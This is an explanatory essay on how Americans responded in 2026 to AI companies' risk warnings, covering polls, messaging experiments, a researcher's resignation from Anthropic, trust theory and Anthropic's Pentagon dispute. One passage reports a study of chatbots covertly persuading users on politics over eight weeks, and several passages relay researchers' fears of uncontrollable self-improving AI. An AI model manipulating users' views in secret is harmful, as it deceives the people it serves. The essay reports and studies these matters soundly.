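The second survey has a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the first had a similar one, the margin of error for a change between the two is about 5 points, so the rise in opposition was real and the small fall in pessimism about AI could be chance. The months between the surveys included Amodei's warning of a "serious employment crisis", the announcement of Mythos, the attack on Altman's house and both companies' calls for a possible slowdown. If warnings had a large and quick effect on how Americans see AI, it should have appeared in the second survey.

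The same survey suggests that people judge AI and data centers separately. Among frequent AI users, 29% expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But 60% of frequent users opposed a local data center, almost as many as the 64% in the other group.

Opponents of data centers mostly give local and practical reasons. When the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked 3,200 adults to explain their views in their own words, opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". Among people who didn't support a local data center, the median tax rebate that they said would change their minds was $10,000, though 22% wanted more than $1 million. Fortune (2026) reported a survey of 6,872 voters by the consultancy Milltown Partners, in which 67% cited rising energy bills and 59% cited the gains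 from AI going mostly to corporations. This last reason sounds much more like Amodei's crisis of trust than like fear of runaway AI.

Data center construction is a much simpler explanation for the timing than the companies' warnings. Change Research (2026) found that in early 2025 most voters had heard little or nothing about data centers in their communities. The companies then started to build more of them. People's stated reasons aren't always their real ones, though, and someone frightened by talk of extinction might find it easier to complain about water.

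### Layoffs

Employers have also told people that AI threatens their jobs, by citing it when they lay off staff. Since 2025, at least seven large companies, including Amazon, IBM and Verizon, have blamed AI when cutting many jobs, according to *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026). In April 2026, Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 positions in one day and gave AI investment as the reason, The Next Web (2026) reported. Cutting staff to pay for AI isn't the same as replacing them with it, and a chief executive may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. But people who lose their jobs this way, or whose friends do, can see the risk without hearing Amodei's warnings.

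Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put the chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%. The average was 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't. For each extra ten hours of use a week, workers' estimates were 3.2 points higher, even among people in the same broad occupation. The researchers suggest that workers learn what AI can do by watching it do their job. People who used it for programming, for example, were more afraid than people who used it to help them write.

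Despite these fears, the researchers found no statistically significant change in layoffs or job openings in the occupations most exposed to AI.

These results point to experience rather than warnings as the source of the fear, but they don't rule warnings out. People who use AI for many hours a week probably also read more about it, and they may be the ones who have seen Amodei's predictions. The survey had no questions about what respondents had read about AI.

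### What happens when people read a warning?

Researchers can avoid the problem of timing with experiments, in which they show a warning to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who didn't see it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest test of warnings about human extinction, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments in 2024, they assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read either five news headlines with short introductions or none. Depending on the group, the headlines were about existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits.

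People who read the existential headlines became more likely to think AI capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. On a 10-point scale the average rose by 0.31, but this was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of things they had tested.

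Hoes and Gilardi tested an objection like Whittaker's, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 on a 10-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. This answers the objection for the public, but not for lawmakers or journalists, who have limited time and may be the people Whittaker has in mind.

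Two other experiments tested warnings about jobs. In one, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told Americans that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. In the other, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), people read a politician's statement about AI and work. Two smaller studies measured opinions before and after a warning, without a control group for it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used articles about catastrophic risks, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used a talk at Harvard.

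| Study | People | Warning | Result | Who was speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800, US and UK, 2024 | Five headlines on existential risk | Belief that AI can cause catastrophe up 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale | News headlines |
| UC Merced | 2,440, US, March 2024 | Job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060 | Slightly more worry about jobs; no change in policy views | Unnamed experts |
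| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418, US, Germany and Italy, late 2024 | AI will worsen working conditions and cut jobs | Demand for government action up 6.7 points | An invented politician |
| Hou and colleagues | 97, US, 2026 | Articles on catastrophic risks | More negative about AI's effect on society; no change on jobs | Published articles |
| Kestin and Soares | 89, Harvard, March 2026 | A 13-minute talk, then discussion | Estimated chance of catastrophe up 6 points, from 51% to 57% | An author who thinks superhuman AI would kill everyone |

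Warnings can therefore change minds, at least for an hour. The study by Hou and colleagues comes closest to testing Baker's claim, because its participants judged whether AI is good or bad for society. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if reading the articles had shifted the average answer as if it hadn't. This is overwhelming evidence that opinions changed, but it doesn't show by how much. The same people had also answered similar questions shortly before, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

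Menon and Zhang, whose forecasts are the most like Amodei's, got the least alarming results. Only the 2060 version clearly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because readers found the nearer dates hard to believe. If so, a prediction of mass job losses within five years may frighten people less than a more cautious one. But the experiment took place in March 2024, before most of the layoffs that companies have blamed on AI, and nearer dates might be easier to believe now.

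The politician's statement had a larger effect on policy views, probably because it also promised protection for workers. That makes it hard to separate the effect of the warning from that of the promise. Battiston and colleagues also tested an optimistic statement, which reduced demand for government action by only 2.6 points. If companies' messages affect people as politicians' do, which is uncertain, cheerful messages will reassure people less than gloomy ones worry them. This would support Amodei's doubts about a marketing campaign, but also Baker's complaint about gloomy messages.

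The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote the study. Even so, 61% of the people in the study didn't change their answer. Those who had heard only a little about the subject changed their answers by 12 points on average, and none of the ten who called themselves experts became more worried. In another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read about safety also barely changed their views.

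Hou and colleagues' main experiment is somewhat relevant to Lehane's request for more careful language. They gave 718 people neutral articles about AI, with or without wording that made AI sound human, such as "how they think". The wording made almost no difference. This suggests that rephrasing a message may do little if the content stays the same, although the experiment tested humanlike language rather than alarming language.

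All these studies probably overstate the effect of a warning in ordinary life, where people can scroll past it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found a large gap of this kind in persuasion by chatbots. One open attempt to persuade people in a paid study shifted their political views by 21 percentage points on a typical question, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion during their everyday use of a chatbot shifted them by 1 point. Headlines may not follow the same pattern, and millions of people have seen warnings about AI many times over several years. A small effect could build up, or fade as the warnings become familiar.

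None of the experiments used an AI company as the speaker, so they can't show how people react when the warning comes from Amodei or Altman. People might believe an executive more than a journalist because he seems to be speaking against his own interest, or less because they suspect him of advertising. Researchers could find out by giving three random groups the same warning and attributing it to Anthropic's chief executive, to a university scientist or to nobody. If they also asked each group what it thought of Claude, and included some people who buy software for their employers, they could test both the claim that the warning turns people against AI and the claim that it makes them want to buy it.

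## What happens when employees speak to the public themselves?

Employees who speak publicly usually reach only a small audience. Since 2023, researchers have left AI companies with public warnings, most of which reached few people beyond those who already followed AI. In September 2026, however, an employee's resignation from Anthropic became national news. Several of his colleagues publicly agreed with him, and politicians in two countries responded within days. Polls from the following weeks give little sign that the resignation changed Americans' overall opinion of AI.

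### Jacob Coxon resigns

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had quit. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns from enormous amounts of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

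Jacob Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no other company to act responsibly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure of the race, and that private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone. He didn't call the safety work at either company fake, and in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, he said that today's AI was safe to use.

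In a post about how the companies talk, Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He added that, if anything, many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reprinted the passage.

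Coxon hadn't been at Anthropic for long. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, cites a report that Coxon joined in July, which would mean he had been there ten weeks at most. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, refers to "3 years of working at the lab", but he spent most of that time at OpenAI. His account of what Anthropic's staff believe therefore needed support from people who had worked there longer.

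### What his colleagues and the company said

He got that support within hours.

| Who | Job | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | "Jacob is correct here"; the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10% |
| Samuel Marks | Leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI models | "The more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" |
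| Joe Benton | Safety researcher at Anthropic | Coxon's account is "broadly accurate" |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist of OpenAI | "This is a time that calls for extreme caution" |

Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence, and wrote that it was trying its best but wasn't clearly on track to have one. Marks, who said he was speaking for himself, not Anthropic, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Pachocki's remark is much vaguer and doesn't endorse anything specific that Coxon said.

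In a calmer official reply, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The spokesperson also repeated the company's call for an industry-wide way to pace powerful models.

Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on September 12 and told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", paddo reports. He also told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that "we need to slow down". Coxon had suggested that a remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable, but Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

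Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though he had already been drafting one. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

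In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones wrote to the prime minister, the United Nations and the OECD to ask for a treaty on superintelligence. Some people feared the end of humanity and others saw hype before a share sale, but Jones thought powerful AI needed rules whether or not the warning was sincere. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* quotes him as saying, "Either way, governments must now step in."

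Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, was less impressed. She complained that Coxon had alarmed the public without saying what anyone should do about it. That's a fair criticism on behalf of ordinary readers, but Coxon did urge other researchers to stop telling themselves that "it's happening anyway" and to call for different conditions.

### What does a view count measure?

Others, some of them far more senior, had said much the same before. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose research underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. The table shows the reach of three later resignation posts, using figures from Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) and from paddo.

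| Who | Left | Job | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-led the team working on control of superintelligence | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Led the safeguards research team | About 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher | Over 100 million overnight; 169 million by September 13 |

Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma warned of a "world in peril" in a letter that NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* called cryptic. Coxon's post got about 28 times as many views as Leike's.

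X adds a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether or not the person reads it, and someone who scrolls past it three times can add three views. The Associated Press reported 100 million views as 100 million people, which can't be right. The view count also leaves out everyone who learned of the resignation from television or a newspaper, so it isn't an upper limit on the audience.

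Reposts take a little more effort than views, and they give a different impression. Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts after 48 hours and Coxon's had 164,000 after five days:

- Sharma: 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 5 reposts per 1,000 views
- Coxon: 164,000 ÷ 169,000,000 = about 1 repost per 1,000 views

Viewers were therefore about five times as likely to pass on Sharma's post as Coxon's. The figures cover different periods and Sharma's are rounded, but a gap this size makes sense if most of Sharma's viewers already followed AI and most of Coxon's didn't.

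### A letter that the bosses signed too

Six weeks before Coxon left, employees of several frontier companies had issued a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version lists 1,171 names, and the total later passed 1,300. The signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

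The employees who signed the letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz noted when he endorsed their request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He also thought the letter showed that many employees were "terrified". The letter's wording is more measured, and nobody knows what the thousands of employees who didn't sign think.

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic signed, as did Pachocki, according to Willison. In the letter, executives and staff jointly said that competition prevents any one company from stopping, so it was hardly a revolt against management. That argument is also convenient for executives. The case against a slowdown is strong too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that about 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and that American companies and officials fear losing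 their lead to China.

### When shop talk becomes national news

Context collapse happens when words meant for one audience reach all of a speaker's audiences at once. Alice Marwick and danah boyd made the term well known in 2011 with research on Twitter users. A doctor can describe a patient's odds differently to a colleague and to the family, but if she posts about them online, everyone reads the same words.

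Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe, for example, would be unusual in a press release but is ordinary in conversation among AI researchers. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. A colleague reading Hubinger's post would have known about such surveys and understood that he was talking about future systems.

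Most newspaper readers had no such background. Hubinger explained that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence that might arise once AI improves itself, but the number spread more easily than these qualifications. City AM printed his explanation under a headline about AI that could "kill all humans", and a reader could easily have thought he meant the chatbot on their phone.

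In *Will AI kill us all?*, Doyle (2026) was surprised by how few people had known what AI researchers believe. The researchers had discussed it openly for years, but in papers, podcasts and forum posts that hardly anyone else reads.

Context collapse also makes it harder for a company to emphasize different things to different audiences, because investors, customers and senators all read the same posts. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) includes a spoof risk factor for the companies' upcoming prospectuses, about employees who "scare the hell out of everyone on a random Tuesday".

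### Availability cascades

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how this can produce what they called an availability cascade. Someone makes a striking claim and others repeat it, which makes it easier to remember and so more plausible. More people then repeat it, some because they believe it and some because they don't want to seem careless about a danger. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so we can't judge from the size of the response to Coxon whether he was right, as Lichtenberg points out.

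A simple model shows that a crowd's agreement can be weak evidence. Suppose a claim is false, and each person's first impression of it is right 60% of the time. People give their opinions in turn. If the first two both believe the claim, the third sensibly goes along with them even if she had doubts, because their two opinions outweigh her one. Everyone after her does the same. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel out, and the next two people are in the same position as the first two were.

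- Both wrong: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- Both right: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- Chance that everyone ends up believing the false claim: 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31

A thousand people may then agree, but their agreement contains no more information than the first two opinions did.

Hubinger, Marks and Benton had worked on the problem for years and knew what their colleagues thought, so they weren't in the position of the third person. As paddo notes, Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, meaning that people who already held a view felt able to say so once others had. That term seems to describe the staff better, while "availability cascade" seems to describe the public better.

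The colleagues' confirmation is excellent evidence that people who build AI fear it could kill everyone. Their views on whether it will are informed but not independent of one another, since the colleagues work together, read the same arguments, and in many cases joined Anthropic because they were already worried.

### Why did this one spread?

Lichtenberg mainly credits timing. In May 2024 few Americans had an opinion about data centers, and by September 2026 most opposed having one nearby, so Coxon was addressing people who were already annoyed with the industry. The timing probably helped, but the July letter came out only six weeks earlier, when public opinion was about the same, and got a much smaller response.

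paddo credits the colleagues, arguing that they turned one man's accusation into a disclosure. The timing fits. Coxon posted in the evening in California, and The Next Web was already reporting Hubinger's reply at about half past midnight there. But the letter also had over a thousand endorsements, including Amodei's, so agreement from insiders can't be enough by itself either.

One difference in language was that the letter asked for "technical and governance tools", while Coxon named two companies and said they were gambling with people's lives. He had also given up a job to say it. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before he would have received his first stock.

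He had also planned the launch. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Some skeptics took this as a sign of a coordinated campaign. The timing suggests that he briefed people in advance, as companies do with every product, but it has no bearing on whether Hubinger and Marks meant what they wrote.

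Chance may have mattered as much as any of this. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let 14,341 people download unknown songs. They divided people into separate groups and showed each group which songs its own members had downloaded. The same song came first in one group and 40th out of 48 in another. Good songs rarely did very badly, but early luck made a large difference. With different early luck, the same post from Coxon might have drawn a very different number of views.

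These explanations can all be partly true. The endorsements were probably the main reason journalists and politicians took the posts seriously, but the 169 million views may be due more to luck and to how X selects what to show people.

### Did it change public opinion?

Alarming headlines about polls followed within ten days. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) and *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) both reported on a Politico survey. Before the resignation, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* had presented a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Quinnipiac University released another poll at the end of September.

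| Poll | Date in 2026 | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | May 29–June 3 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico | Reported September 16 | There is a risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Released September 30 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The 27% and 73% figures measure different views, so the difference between them doesn't show a rise. Calling extinction likely is a much stronger statement than seeing a risk of it, and someone can be "somewhat concerned" about an event they consider very improbable. "Terrified" is also the wrong word for the Politico respondents, since The Express Tribune describes the risk they saw as moderate. In October 2025, eleven months before Coxon's post, Android Central had already reported a poll under a headline about most Americans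 expecting AI to destroy humanity. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

Concern was also growing before September. YouGov found that more Americans worried about AI ending the human race later in 2025 than in March of that year. Another YouGov article, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but stayed at about 45% among conservatives. Because the rise took place over three years and only among liberals, it looks more like a partisan shift than the effect of a single post.

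Quinnipiac provides the best before-and-after comparison because it asked about AI's effect on people's daily lives in both March and September. The share expecting more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September, and the share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times. Coxon's warning may have made people more worried about extinction without changing how they expect AI to affect their daily lives. Even on the question of harm to humanity, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to cause it, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

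A survey question from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, could measure the effect better. Since December 2022 the group has asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counted how many name AI without prompting. If it asked again after September and found a jump from its last few surveys, Coxon's resignation would be a likely cause, but so would Amodei's interviews in the same week.

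### Does dissent show candor or concealment?

Stanciuc sees Hubinger's reply as honest rather than hypocritical. A company that wanted to keep its staff's fears quiet could have told him to delete the post, and many companies would have. Anthropic had also said something similar officially. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* points out that Anthropic's 2023 statement on safety called making powerful AI reliably safe an unsolved problem and admitted that the company's research might fail.

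The same facts can count against the company. If Anthropic had been as plain with the public as Hubinger was, his post wouldn't have been news. Anthropic can have some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and still have no plan for superintelligence, if nobody else has one either. The spokesperson mentioned only the safeguards, which is selective emphasis. Amodei told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. He presumably meant other companies, since his spokesperson had just said that Anthropic was always transparent.

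These two readings are compatible. Anthropic's staff seem to have unusual freedom to speak, and they use it to say things that the company puts more softly. But we can't tell what most employees think from the few who choose to post. Anthropic could easily check Marks's claim that senior staff are the most worried. It already surveys its employees about AI's benefits, so it could also ask them about extinction and publish the answers by seniority.

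### Who is free to speak?

Departing employees haven't always had this freedom. In May 2024, days after Leike left OpenAI, Vox reported that the company had required people leaving to promise never to criticize it, and had threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. They also couldn't mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he expected it to cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman apologized, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. That July, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's departure agreements had contained similar terms, and said it wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

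People who left before mid-2024 and stayed silent were not necessarily satisfied. Employees who leave now must still keep trade secrets, which may be why Coxon's posts describe what people believe and contain no documents or test results that an outsider could check.

California has protected some whistleblowers at frontier AI companies since January 2026. Its law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, and protects them when they report a danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover public statements, such as posts on X, or employees in other roles, such as pretraining researchers.

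## What does this do to trust in the companies and in AI research?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both did things that a company interested only in sales might not have done. These actions are better evidence about the companies than anything in their commercials, but they mostly show that a company will sometimes keep a particular promise even when doing so hurts it. It is much harder to tell whether either company deserves trust in general, and hardly anyone has measured whether distrust of the companies has spread to AI researchers elsewhere.

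### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In 1995 the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published an influential model of trust in organizations. They argued that people's willingness to rely on someone they can't check rests on three judgments:

- **Ability:** Is the other party good at this particular task?
- **Benevolence:** Does it wish me well, apart from what it gains from me?
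- **Integrity:** Does it follow principles that I accept, such as keeping its word?

The same person can answer these questions differently about one company. The father who lets ChatGPT plan his dinners but won't show it his daughter's prescription trusts OpenAI's ability but doubts its integrity.

A commercial gives viewers a little evidence of a company's ability, because they can try what it shows. It gives them almost no evidence of benevolence, since any company can hire a good agency. A specific promise, such as Anthropic's line that ads aren't coming to Claude, at least gives people something to hold the company to later. Technical reports are much better evidence of ability, and outsiders can repeat some of the tests. They are also some evidence of integrity when a company reports results that embarrass it, but the best evidence of integrity is what a company does when keeping its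 word becomes expensive. Benevolence is the hardest to judge, because almost any good deed can also be good for business.

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people should aim to trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't, rather than simply to trust more. Suppose a company keeps six of its ten promises. Someone who believes all ten is wrong about four, and someone who believes none is wrong about six. A good commercial can persuade the second person to believe all ten, but neither person knows which promises to believe. O'Neill also doubted that publishing more information would solve this, because people can't use information they can't follow or check. A system card helps most people only if someone independent reads it for them.

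### What makes an action convincing?

Economists call an action a costly signal if it supports a claim because someone who didn't mean the claim would lose a lot by taking that action. Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. He argued that employers can use even a useless course to identify able students if less able ones find it too hard to be worth finishing.

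The same reasoning applies to a company that delays a model for safety reasons. Here is an example with invented numbers. A careful company loses $200 million by waiting, because it wanted to fix the model anyway. A careless one sees nothing to fix and loses $400 million. Both would gain a reputation for caution worth $300 million in extra business:

- Careful company: 300 − 200 = $100 million gained
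- Careless company: 300 − 400 = $100 million lost

Only the careful company delays, so people can infer from a delay that a company is careful. But if the reputation were worth $500 million, both companies would gain by delaying, and people could no longer use a delay to distinguish them. Displays of caution therefore become weaker evidence of care as customers and investors reward them more.

Whether a choice shows principle depends on what the company expected to lose when it made it. A risky choice can still show principle if the company later profits from it, but a penalty it didn't expect is not evidence of principle.

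### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best case to examine because a court has published much of the record. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. That fall, the department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

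On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

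So Anthropic knew what it was risking. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, which made it harder for the company to back down later.

In March, Anthropic's executives told a court that the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company could cost it billions in sales and harm its reputation (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, 2026).

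| Business affected | Amount | Status in March |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | More than $150 million a year | Anthropic expected to lose it at once |
| All public-sector business | More than $500 million in 2026 | Could shrink or disappear |
| A partner's project for the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million in expected sales | Lost to a rival model |
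| Talks with financial institutions | About $180 million | Disrupted |
| The whole company | "Multiple billions" in 2026 | Possible |

A few days earlier, Amodei (2026) had given customers a calmer account in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, saying that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected because the designation covered only work done directly under the department's contracts. Both accounts can be true. Most customers have no defense work, but some might misread the designation or want to avoid trouble, and more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts. Still, Amodei had reason to reassure customers and the executives had reason to show the court serious harm, so the executives' figure of "multiple billions" is probably near the top of the plausible range.

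The contract was small. Semafor's *Anthropic’s popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026) cites the writer Scott Alexander's estimate that defense work was perhaps 5% of Anthropic's business. At Anthropic's revenue pace in the first half of 2026, $100 million a year would be about 0.3% of revenue. The designation put much more at risk because it could have frightened away companies that had nothing to do with the military.

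The worst doesn't seem to have happened by October. In its prospectus, Anthropic still said only that it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus also listed the Commerce Department's June restrictions on exports of two Claude models, which Anthropic switched off for all customers until the restrictions were lifted. It is unclear whether the restrictions were related to the refusal.

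### Did Anthropic profit from it?

The public response was quick. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on February 27 and another 51% the next day, according to Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, which uses estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower:

1.37 × 1.51 = 2.07

So downloads doubled in two days. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's own count of more than a million sign-ups a day that week.

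OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. On February 28, almost four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app as on the day before. Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (O'Brien, 2026, *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*). The damage was smaller than the uninstall figures suggest. ChatGPT's US downloads rose 14% on Friday, then fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, leaving them only about 6% below Thursday's level. Its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

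Claude either kept its new users or gained others. Its share of the US chatbot app market rose from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% to 38.1%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

The Super Bowl films and a new model, both released earlier in February, also contributed to Claude's rise. Claude entered the top 10 of Apple's US app store on February 13, 9to5Mac reported, but by Lee's figures, it was more than 20 places below first on February 22. If both sources used the same chart, Claude had lost some of its gains from the Super Bowl before the dispute peaked, and the dispute probably caused most of the second rise.

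Opinion about the dispute depended heavily on party. When Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) described both positions to 1,541 registered voters in March, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. Democrats favored Anthropic 78% to 4%, while Republicans favored Hegseth 62% to 14%. Republicans had been more evenly split before Trump's order. In a February 25 poll reported by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, 44% of Republicans who knew about the dispute thought penalizing Anthropic was necessary and 39% thought it was overreach. The two polls asked different questions, but many Republicans may have made up their minds after Trump gave his order.

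Some of this may have been predictable, since Anthropic's position was popular before the company faced any consequences for it. In the February 25 poll, 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, and 29% thought they should have to give the military full access. By the end of May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, more than OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), though this was due much more to its sales to programmers than to the dispute.

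Refusing would have been a strange bet, though a conceivable one, for a company that cared only about money. On February 26, the government was threatening to cut Anthropic off from every defense contractor and perhaps to take control of its product. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will keep these two limits under pressure. It is weak evidence about other limits, since Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions and allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations.

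Amodei argued in part that AI wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Missy Cummings, a former fighter pilot who runs a robotics center at George Mason University, agreed but told O'Brien that "he caused this mess", because Anthropic had led the industry in exaggerating what the technology could do. She blamed Anthropic and the Pentagon equally, since the Pentagon had fired people who would have advised against bad uses.

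### Two courts disagree about trust

The refusal that won over many customers made the government trust Anthropic less. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, ability wasn't the problem, as Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". The government's lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The California court wrote in August that the remaining issue was "trust". The government said it could not rely on Anthropic to keep its models sound because the company had been hostile in the press and had criticized the department's views.

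The judge didn't believe this fear was genuine. She pointed out that the department had kept negotiating after the designation, telling Anthropic "we are very close here", and was still discussing work involving the company's newest model. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its opinions.

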